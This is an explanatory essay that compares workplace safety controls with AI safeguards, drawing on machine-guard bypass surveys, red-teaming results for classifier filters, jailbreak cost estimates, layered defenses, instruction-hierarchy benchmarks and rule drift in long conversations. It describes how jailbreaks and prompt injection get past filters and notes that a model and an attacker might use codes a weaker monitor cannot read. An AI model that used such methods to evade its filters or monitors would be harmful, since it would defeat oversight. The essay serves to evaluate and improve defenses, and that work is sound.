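Hospitals have borrowed the hierarchy from industry, but most of their safety measures come from its lower levels. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) classifies 42 measures that teams in four British hospitals planned after looking for hazards in their own work. Of these, 35 were administrative controls, 6 were engineering controls and 1 was a substitution, which replaced a mixture of devices for preventing blood clots with a single standard pump. The paper also cites an earlier review of hospital accident investigations, in which 78% of the measures were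 administrative and 3.3% eliminated a hazard.

Better investigations have not changed the pattern much. England's National Health Service recently told investigators to examine whole systems instead of searching for a root cause. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one mental health trust. Most recommendations in both sets were administrative. Two of the 57 older recommendations were for changes to the physical environment, such as installing lockers, while none of the more than 130 newer ones were.

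The Danish construction study suggests that managers don't turn down stronger measures more often than weaker ones. The coordinators met with 71 refusals, and by the study's percentages, people on the projects refused about one in five proposals for administrative controls and about the same share for engineering controls. The coordinators proposed more administrative controls, although they may have held back ideas they expected to be refused.

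In *Use of the Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC) Technique*, Card, Simsekler and colleagues offer another explanation: healthcare workers, unlike engineers, do not learn to design solutions. They asked 65 people, mostly recruits from healthcare networks, to suggest remedies for two hospital accidents. For the second accident, some participants worked through a list of prompts such as "elimination" and "design controls". The non-administrative share of their ideas rose from 10% to 29%, while the other participants' share fell from 18% to 12%. A short list can evidently widen the range of options people consider, whether or not its order is right.

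These counts don't show that rules fail in hospitals, because none of the studies measured harm to patients. Card and colleagues do cite one piece of evidence on reliability, an analysis of hospital inspections by the patient-safety specialist James Bagian. Compliance with engineering changes was essentially the same whether or not inspections were announced, but compliance with administrative controls was much lower when they were unannounced. This fits the old argument that rules need constant supervision, though finding a rule in use does not show that it prevents harm.

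### Three objections to ranking at all

Liberati and colleagues doubt that the hierarchy can predict which measures will work. They object that its labels hide differences in quality, and that it does not account for whether a measure fits the hazard or how an organization puts it into practice. They do not think hospitals should write fewer rules and install more hardware.

The paper's own classification illustrates the complaint about labels. Its "administrative controls" include a trolley stocked with equipment for treating sepsis, a twice-daily team briefing, and a poster announcing the month's best performer, which are unlikely to work equally well.

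The Campbell review includes a study of Televerket, a Swedish telephone company that tried four ways of making its drivers safer and compared each with a control group over about two years. The odds ratio for accidents was 0.53 for small-group discussions, 0.60 for driver training and 0.72 for a group bonus for avoiding accidents. It was 1.39 for a safety campaign with films and pamphlets, though that increase may have been due to chance. All four tried to change how people drove, but their effects ranged from nearly halving the odds of an accident to possibly raising them. Engineering controls also vary in their effects. Mobile lifts for moving patients made no difference to injuries at one medical center, and at a community hospital the reviewers thought an apparent drop in injuries might reflect less reporting. Staff at both places seldom used the lifts.

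So a measure's level is a poor guide to how well that particular measure will work. The level is still informative on average, since the reviewers found that approaches aimed at individuals had little or no effect overall. A safety manager who knew nothing else about two proposals should probably choose the physical one, but would learn more by finding out how good each proposal is.

To show that a measure should fit the problem, Liberati and colleagues give the example of staff who lack knowledge of a procedure, where training may do more good than new equipment. The Campbell results partly support this. The weaker behavioral programs often tried to prevent every kind of injury at once, while measures did better if they rested on firm evidence about what caused a specific injury. This also complicates the case for engineering controls. A safety needle can only prevent needle injuries, so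 some of its advantage over a general safety course may come from being specific rather than from being equipment.

Protection from heat fits the hierarchy less well. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain* (Morris, Jay and colleagues, 2020) drew on 36 systematic reviews and scored each remedy for effectiveness. In ideal settings the best scores went to air-conditioning, an engineering control, and to special cooling garments, which the hierarchy would rank last because the worker wears them. That bottom level also includes ordinary protective clothing, which contributes to heat strain by trapping heat. How well a remedy works also depends heavily on the setting. Air-conditioning is of little use on a building site, and wetting the skin does not help someone in a sealed suit.

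This example is weaker evidence against the ranking than it first appears. Many of the underlying reviews concerned athletic performance, and people in a trial generally wear what the researchers give them. The scores therefore measure how well a cooling garment works while someone is wearing it, not whether a roofer will still be wearing it in late August. The hierarchy puts equipment last largely because workers may not keep using it.

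Of the three objections, the one about implementation matters most to anyone using the ranking to choose a measure. Liberati and colleagues point out that a measure's success depends on support from managers, on influential clinicians and on whether staff regard it as legitimate, none of which appears in its label. The Campbell reviewers rated a quarter of the studies at high risk of bias because the workplace had not clearly delivered the measure or the workers had not clearly adopted it, and they could not judge this risk in another 30%.

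The needle studies suggest that the objection is partly right. Removing the old needles is a management decision, and it may explain the difference between the 51% and 22% reductions. A hospital that buys safety needles has chosen an engineering control, but it gets the full benefit only if it also removes the old ones. Once they are gone, nobody has to keep persuading nurses to use the safety needles. Engineering controls need good implementation, but most of the effort can come at the start, whereas a rule needs it every day.

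Liberati and colleagues prefer to sort measures into types without ranking them, and to choose among them according to the setting. They say that applying the hierarchy directly to clinical work "lacks validity and usefulness". This claim goes further than their evidence, because they classified plans and did not track patient outcomes. Their objections are good reasons to distrust a fine-grained ranking, but weaker reasons to drop the broad preference for measures that do not rely on continual good behavior.

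### Why workers bypass machine guards

Most of this research doesn't cover how well protections hold up when people try to defeat them, which AI developers need to know. A nurse may neglect to use a safety needle, but not out of a wish to be pricked. The closest workplace counterpart to deliberately defeating an AI safeguard is probably bypassing a machine guard, which German accident insurers have studied for two decades.

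*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. The experts estimated that people had tampered with the protection on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, temporarily or permanently, according to the insurers' federation now called DGUV. Their reasons included making the work simpler or faster, but DGUV also reported that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing the device.

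A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the safeguard was permanently out of action. Most respondents thought the problem had shrunk over ten years, but the drop from 37% is weak evidence of this, because both figures are experts' estimates and the later survey recruited people through trade fairs and social media. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was still 39.6%.

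The reasons had hardly changed. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up the machine (52%) and repairs (51%) as the jobs for which people defeat safeguards. All three may require a worker to watch the machine move at close range, and a guard that stops it when opened gets in the way. Movable guards of this sort fared worst, and 45% of respondents said people defeated them frequently or permanently. Only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which workers find less of a hindrance.

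About half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been bypassed. Workers had bypassed safeguards on an estimated 33% of machines in companies that tolerated the practice and 22.9% in companies that did not. If those estimates are roughly right, disapproval reduces bypassing but does not prevent most of it. One respondent in five had seen the manufacturer's staff bypass a safeguard, and some reported machines that arrived with a spare part for defeating the safety switch. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, reports about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering.

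People in other workplaces also disable safety equipment. *Reducing Waste in Healthcare through Occupational Safety and Health Measures*, a study of Taiwanese manufacturers, describes employers and workers dismantling protective devices to raise production. In *Perceptions and protective experiences regarding reproductive hazards among operating room healthcare workers*, a participant says that surgeons disliked the smoke suction on surgical instruments, so staff often cut the tubing.

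These cases show that an engineering control can depend on cooperation. Nobody has to choose to use it, but it works only if nobody removes it, and people often remove it when it slows them down. Some chatbot users may also work around safeguards that get in their way. For example, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid one, and is wrongly refused, may reword the question until the filter lets it through. Developers could reduce this kind of evasion by building safeguards that obstruct legitimate work less, as the German respondents recommended for machines.

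An adversarial user has a different motive from a machine operator. The operator wants to clear a jam without the blade hurting anyone, and has a strong reason to be careful because the hand near the blade is usually their own. Someone seeking help with a poisoning wants exactly what the filter is meant to block. They plan to hurt somebody else, and a more convenient filter would not change that plan.

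## Adversarial tests of filters and layered safeguards

Developers and outside groups use red teaming to test how well an AI filter blocks people who are seeking forbidden answers. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system and record what gets through. Most of the tests below involve requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or with cyberattacks. They measure reliability against adversarial users and are much less informative about cases where someone follows bad medical advice in good faith.

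### How a classifier decides what to block

The filters in these tests are classifiers. To build one, the developer gathers examples of text it should block and text it should allow, then trains a language model, often a small one, to tell them apart. The classifier gives each new text a score, roughly the probability that the text is harmful, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses.

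A toxicology student's question can look much like a poisoner's, so a classifier gives some harmful and harmless texts similar scores. Lowering the threshold for blocking therefore catches more harmful texts but also causes more false refusals. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier that separates the two groups better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that classifiers generally did better when they were larger or were trained on more examples or a wider variety of them.

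That paper describes the filter Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may discuss. The example rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and software translates and rewords them for variety. One classifier learns to judge the user's message. A second checks the model's answer after every token (a word or part of a word), predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can cut it off mid-sentence.

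To set the thresholds for the improved version of the filter, the researchers limited false refusals and looked for the settings that caught the most attacks within that limit. For example, on one public collection of chats, the filters could raise the refusal rate for longer conversations by at most half a percentage point. Another company might catch more attacks with the same classifier by accepting more false refusals, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false refusal rate.

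### Three thousand hours of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions with a single method. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give.

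None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. These figures may overstate how much information got past the safeguards, because the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. They may also understate it, because participants could be paid for answers with half the unprotected model's detail and had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

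The prototype's threshold was far too low for a product, since it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. The result therefore showed that a filter could withstand a long attack, but not that such a filter was practical to deploy.

The red teaming also exposed a fault in the software around the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that this software had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier had flagged the output.

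Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked without it, and the input classifier stopped about six in seven of the rest.

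This comparison is directly relevant to the ranking because the classifiers, which form a barrier around the model, did far better than the training, which changes the model itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the training because the red teamers had designed their prompts to get past a model that already had it, but they had also designed them to get past the classifiers.

The improved version used smaller classifiers, and its main test used rules about chemical weapons only. Programs generated the attacks by combining known techniques, including kinds the classifiers had not seen in training. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. They also led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (0.38%) and increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more among chemistry questions. With rules covering all CBRN weapons, the false refusal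 rate was about 1.74%.

A safety-trained model without filters let through 14% of the attacks by human red teamers and 86% of the automated attacks. The red teamers had often altered their questions so much that even an unrestricted model gave no harmful answer, while the researchers had removed such failures from the automated set. An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the defense, so comparisons within a single test are more informative than comparisons between tests.

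The focus on universal jailbreaks also needs justifying, because the red teamers did extract some harmful information. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert cannot recognize a wrong answer. The most successful red teamer got full answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The true chance is probably higher, because a method that works on one question often works on the next, so real steps are unlikely to be independent.

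### A cheaper successor

Anthropic built its next filter in response to failures in the first design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red teaming of the first design produced 13 high-risk attacks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the attacks got it to answer all eight. The older output classifier judged each answer without seeing the question, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own.

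The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier has to examine only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they used a linear probe as the first stage. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

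The table shows how each version did under red teaming. Computing cost is relative to the older design.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
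| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest gain. The size of the improvement in false refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their table gives a rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the older design. These figures also count every refusal on real traffic, including any that were correct.

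The gain in reliability is plausible but rests on very few high-risk attacks. If the final system were no better than the older design, red teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through. Red teamers took 30 hours to find the one high-risk attack on the final system, and they found no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours.

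Paid participants did not find a universal jailbreak in the two-stage system either, despite 569,000 attempts. Expert red teamers outside that program did find one, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a different group might also find one in the final system.

### How long an expert needs

A company that tests its own filter knows the design and chooses the questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested many companies' products as complete systems, including whatever training, filters and monitoring each developer had added. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

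The institute measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find such a jailbreak. In one test on biological misuse, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. In another, on a model released six months later, the expert needed more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. The stronger safeguards made the attack take about 40 times longer to find, but both attacks worked about equally well.

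Progress has been uneven across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the institute's figures as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason is that some monitoring covers only one subject. Another may be that developers can set a strict filter threshold for subjects that few people have a legitimate reason to ask about. The institute also found that a model answered some requests without any jailbreak, even in a category its developer was trying to defend.

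Developers differ just as much. Among very recent releases, some systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute attributes this mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defenses and which of its products it applies them to. A more capable model is not necessarily safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded (R² = 0.097). F5 Labs (2026), which publishes security rankings, found a similar pattern in July. The average performance of the latest flagship models ranged from about 38% to 53%, but their security scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

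Expert time is easy to interpret, and unlike testing with a fixed set of prompts, measuring it lets attackers learn as they go. However, the 40-fold difference comes from only two models and depends on who was attacking them. A tester who already knows a working method will finish quickly, and testers improve with practice. The measure also covers only the first discovery. After someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes, as the institute's first test showed.

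The institute still sees value in delaying access to dangerous capabilities, which a filter can do even if it eventually fails. If strong safeguards on leading models keep a dangerous capability out of easy reach for a year, governments and companies can use that year to prepare. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

### What an attack costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran the same attacks on several companies' models and estimated the cost of a successful attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 known techniques. A computer combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded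 on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, because nobody found a working attack whose cost could be measured. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, and an attacker with enough money could keep looking.

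The dollar figures probably overstate how hard it is to break the weaker models, because they are based on random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Even with random search, breaking Grok in cybersecurity alone cost only $24. However, the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as market prices.

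Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to what the model does. They left out adaptive attacks because these require far more resources to run, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The UK institute's experts adapt their attacks as they go. A model could therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still fail against a patient specialist without the two findings contradicting each other.

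Compared with human judgments, the automated graders missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. They also did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, which could matter because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers should not rely on it.

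A new version of a model does not always resist jailbreaks better than the old one. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Grok's developer may have fixed the safeguards for biology but not for the other domains, which would fit the UK institute's finding that protection varies by topic.

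### Rates per attempt and refusals by provider

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan updated in December 2026, covers more recent models and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest in November with 24 models, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

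Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker has more than a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. But a single break achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, since it may yield only one forbidden answer and the attacker might have to start over for the next. A rate of 1% or 2% at Gray Swan is therefore compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak in an earlier model from the same developer.

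An average success rate per attempt also mixes skilled attackers with unskilled ones. In contest data covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Most participants never succeeded, while the 1,179 who did averaged about 133 successful attempts each. A developer worried about a few determined experts would learn more from the success rate of the best participants.

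None of these figures shows which safeguard was responsible for the result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a Safety Index on December 1, treats refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's interface. Refusals come mainly from the model's training, while blocks come from software around the model. The difference matters to a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it gets the trained refusals with the weights but not the provider's filters.

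The index combines the share of harmful requests that a system refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. A system that refused everything would therefore not get the top score. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and its adversarial part uses common techniques, so it is closer to a check on basic protection than to an expert attack.

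Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. A proprietary model's lead over an open-weight one may therefore come from its filters. A buyer can use the index to compare how reliably products refuse, but not to determine which model has better safety training.

### The arithmetic of layers

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A second safeguard adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first.

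Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second filter also misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get through both. But if the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, 6% of all attacks (0.1 × 0.6) get through both.

Testing each filter separately would not reveal this problem. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100, and the second misses 60 of those. If the second would also miss 40 of the other 900, its miss rate when tested alone is still 10%. The developer has to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

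When the prototype's attacks were replayed, 2% got past the input classifier and 0.5% got past both classifiers, so the output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. To tell whether the two fail independently, we also need the output classifier's miss rate across all attacks. If that rate is also about a quarter, they fail independently, but if it is 5%, they tend to miss the same attacks.

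A second barrier also adds false refusals. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 2% if their mistakes are independent. This trade-off limits how many barriers a developer can add before customers complain.

Anthropic's two-stage design avoids the extra refusals because the first stage blocks nothing by itself and only sends suspicious exchanges to the second. But a dangerous exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently missed 10% of dangerous exchanges, together they would miss 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, compared with 10% for the second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the first stage very sensitive, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks and passed on about a tenth of all traffic. The final system passed on about 5.5% and also used the probe's score in deciding whether to block.

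People call both arrangements "layers", although one is meant to stop more attacks and the other mainly to save money. The number of layers a company has is therefore a poor guide to how well it is protected.

### What the layers have in common

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's safeguards by stage of development: sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI strengthened these measures after a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that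 involves tools.

Not all of these measures protect against the same threat. The research sandbox doesn't stop someone who asks the released chatbot for help with a poison, because that person never encounters it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices that address misuse: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The evaluations guide decisions about the other four but don't stop attackers directly. Those four act at different points, so they are more likely to fail for different reasons.

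Sharma and colleagues justify their layered safeguards with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer has holes but a stack of layers still blocks a threat as long as the holes don't line up. The layers in their prototype could easily have shared weaknesses. Both classifiers learned from examples based on the same constitution, so any danger that its rules left out would have been missing from both sets of examples. The researchers also built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model being guarded, so a disguise that confused the model might have confused the classifiers as well.

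Cunningham and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this happens. They compared the scores of three classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. Two were separate language models, and the third was the probe. The two language models' scores agreed more closely with each other than the larger model's scores did with the probe's. Combining the larger language model with the probe reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining it with the smaller one reduced them only modestly. The probe was trained on similar data, so its advantage probably came from reading the model's internal activity instead of its text. This gives developers a good reason to choose a second filter that works differently from the first.

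Models from different companies also share some weaknesses. Timm and colleagues found that some attack techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in all the domains they tested. Using one of these models to check the other would therefore provide less independence than their different developers suggest. Timm and colleagues also warn that disguised or indirect wording can often get past filters that read only text, and they recommend combining such filters with monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity.

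Upgrading a model can make an unchanged filter less effective. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker and a capable model may be able to communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. The filter would perform as well as before on old attacks but miss these new ones. Developers who upgrade the model and keep the filter therefore need to test the two together again.

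Layers are more likely to fail together against adversarial users than in fixed tests, because these users search for inputs that get past every layer. If attackers can tell which layer stopped them, they can work on getting past it while keeping whatever already gets past the others. The 1% figure for independent layers assumes that attacks aren't adapted to the defenses. A fairer test would give red teamers time to work against the complete system, as Anthropic and the UK institute did.

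How long a layer stays useful also depends on whether its vulnerabilities get fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Even a public jailbreak may go unfixed. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, and a published jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it unchanged. DeepSeek has also released the model's weights, so repairing its own service would not fix the copies people have already downloaded.

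## Experiments on system prompts and retraining

Attack tests on a complete product seldom show which safeguard failed, so researchers change one safeguard and keep the rest fixed. They have done this with the system prompt and retraining, the two mitigations meant to change how the model itself behaves.

The results depend on what a user can change. Most users can only type messages, but some business customers can also write the system prompt or supply the first words of the model's answer. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, and some companies let customers fine-tune models hosted on the company's servers. A mitigation can therefore work well against users who can only type messages but be useless against those who can retrain the model.

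### Why a model has to learn whom to follow

A chatbot's software joins the developer's system prompt, the user's messages and any text from tools, such as web pages, into one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are just more tokens. Nothing in the software forces the model to prioritize the system prompt. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine, whoever wrote it.

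The OpenAI researchers tried to train the missing priority into GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and put them in different parts of the sequence. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-priority instruction were not there, or to refuse if that was impossible.

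The training improved defense against system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training examples contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI later addressed that side effect in *IH-Challenge* (2026). They point out that a model can score well on this kind of training by refusing whenever the word "password" appears, so they added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. Throughout the training, a second model wrote new attacks aimed at the first model's remaining weaknesses.

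Retraining raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of instruction priority from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human red teamers who adapted their attacks, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. With a safety policy in the system prompt, retraining reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7%. The reliability of a system prompt therefore depends on the model's training, and a developer who tests a prompt on one model can't assume it will work on the next.

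The gains came with small declines on two other measures. The model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady.

### How often models follow the developer

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which two instructions conflict, running each scenario five times per model. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's instructions, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. When the user's instructions conflicted with text from a tool, such as an email containing a hidden command, they followed the user in 69.6%.

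Averages hide large differences that matter to developers. GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt 98.3% of the time, while Qwen 3 235B did so only 60.4% of the time. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but only 61.2% against text from tools. These models were available by July 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The wording of the rule made a large difference. On 99 scenarios, a plainly stated rule held 78.3% of the time. The figure rose to 93.2% when the researchers added clauses that ruled out tricks such as encoded text and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A stricter version that also dictated the exact refusal scored 85.0%, but that drop is hard to interpret because a model that kept the rule was still marked as failing if it refused in different words.

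A developer can improve a system prompt a good deal in an afternoon, but how much this helps depends on the model. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31% against commands hidden in tool text. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok 4.20 to 88.9% but Nova 2 Lite to only 35.2%.

When the system prompt and the user conflicted, models did worst at following restrictions on tools. If the system prompt banned every tool and the user asked for something that needed one, models obeyed the ban only 53.2% of the time. Disabling the tools in software would have stopped all of these calls, so an engineering control is clearly more reliable than an instruction here.

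Two features of the benchmark limit what we can conclude from it about safety. Most of the forbidden behavior was harmless in itself, such as using a banned word, because McCauley and colleagues wanted to separate instruction priority from safety training. A model might follow a rule about poisons more strictly than a rule about vocabulary. Each scenario also had only one user message, so the benchmark didn't test repeated attempts after a refusal.

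In some models, the system prompt has less authority than ordinary user text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 conflicts between rules about matters such as language and tone. It compared how often each model followed a rule in the system prompt with how often it followed the same rule when both competing rules were in the user's message. Three models followed the rule more often when it came from the system prompt, and three others, including two Llama models, followed it less often. Jailbreak-style wording from the user reduced the two Llama models' compliance with the system prompt almost to zero. This matters most to people who run open-weight models without a provider's filter.

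### Rules in long conversations

A model may follow a rule in its system prompt early in a conversation but break it later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the system prompt has less influence on the next word as it becomes a smaller share of the text the model is processing.

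*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models kept following a user's rules over 50 turns. The simulated user gave a rule about form or style in the first message, then asked everyday questions and never challenged the rule. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by an average of 26% for a single rule, 38% for three rules given together, and 63% for three rules introduced one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule but 40% when the rules accumulated.

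Accuracy returned to about its starting level whenever the user replaced the old rule with a new one, but it then fell faster than it had at the start. This suggests a simple remedy: the software could repeat the developer's rules every few turns. However, the experiment used new rules, not repeated ones. The rules also came from the user, and a model might follow rules in a system prompt for longer.

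Models can break constraints they still remember, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the violations. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) asked models to restate their constraints after each turn, and they did so almost perfectly while breaking them. When the prompts applied pressure, the share of Gemini Flash-Lite's runs that broke a constraint it could still recite rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second and 86.8% at the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also found that drift over 12 turns depended heavily on the model, and that a model could pass a memory check and still violate the rule, which makes asking a chatbot whether it remembers its instructions a poor safety test.

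These results give mixed support to session limits. If obedience declines gradually over 50 turns, a cap at 20 avoids the worst of the decline. But no practical cap will help if most of the damage comes at the second turn, as it did for Flash-Lite.

Some software summarizes the early part of very long conversations to save space, and this can drop rules the model needs. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) scattered 20 project rules through an 88-turn conversation and summarized it three times in succession. The model lost 53% of the rules and used ordinary defaults instead, without signaling that anything was missing. Developers can avoid this by keeping safety rules in a system prompt that the software sends in full every time.

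Models break an operator's rules far more often when a user is trying to make them do so than when a conversation is merely long. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested the kind of rules an operator might write for its product and counted only clear violations. GPT-4o violated 0.2% of them in single exchanges and 0.1% in ordinary longer conversations, but 25.1% when an attacking program planned the conversation and could try five strategies. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 1.8% to 84.4%. An operator who tested only with cooperative users would have missed most of these failures.

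### What retraining changes

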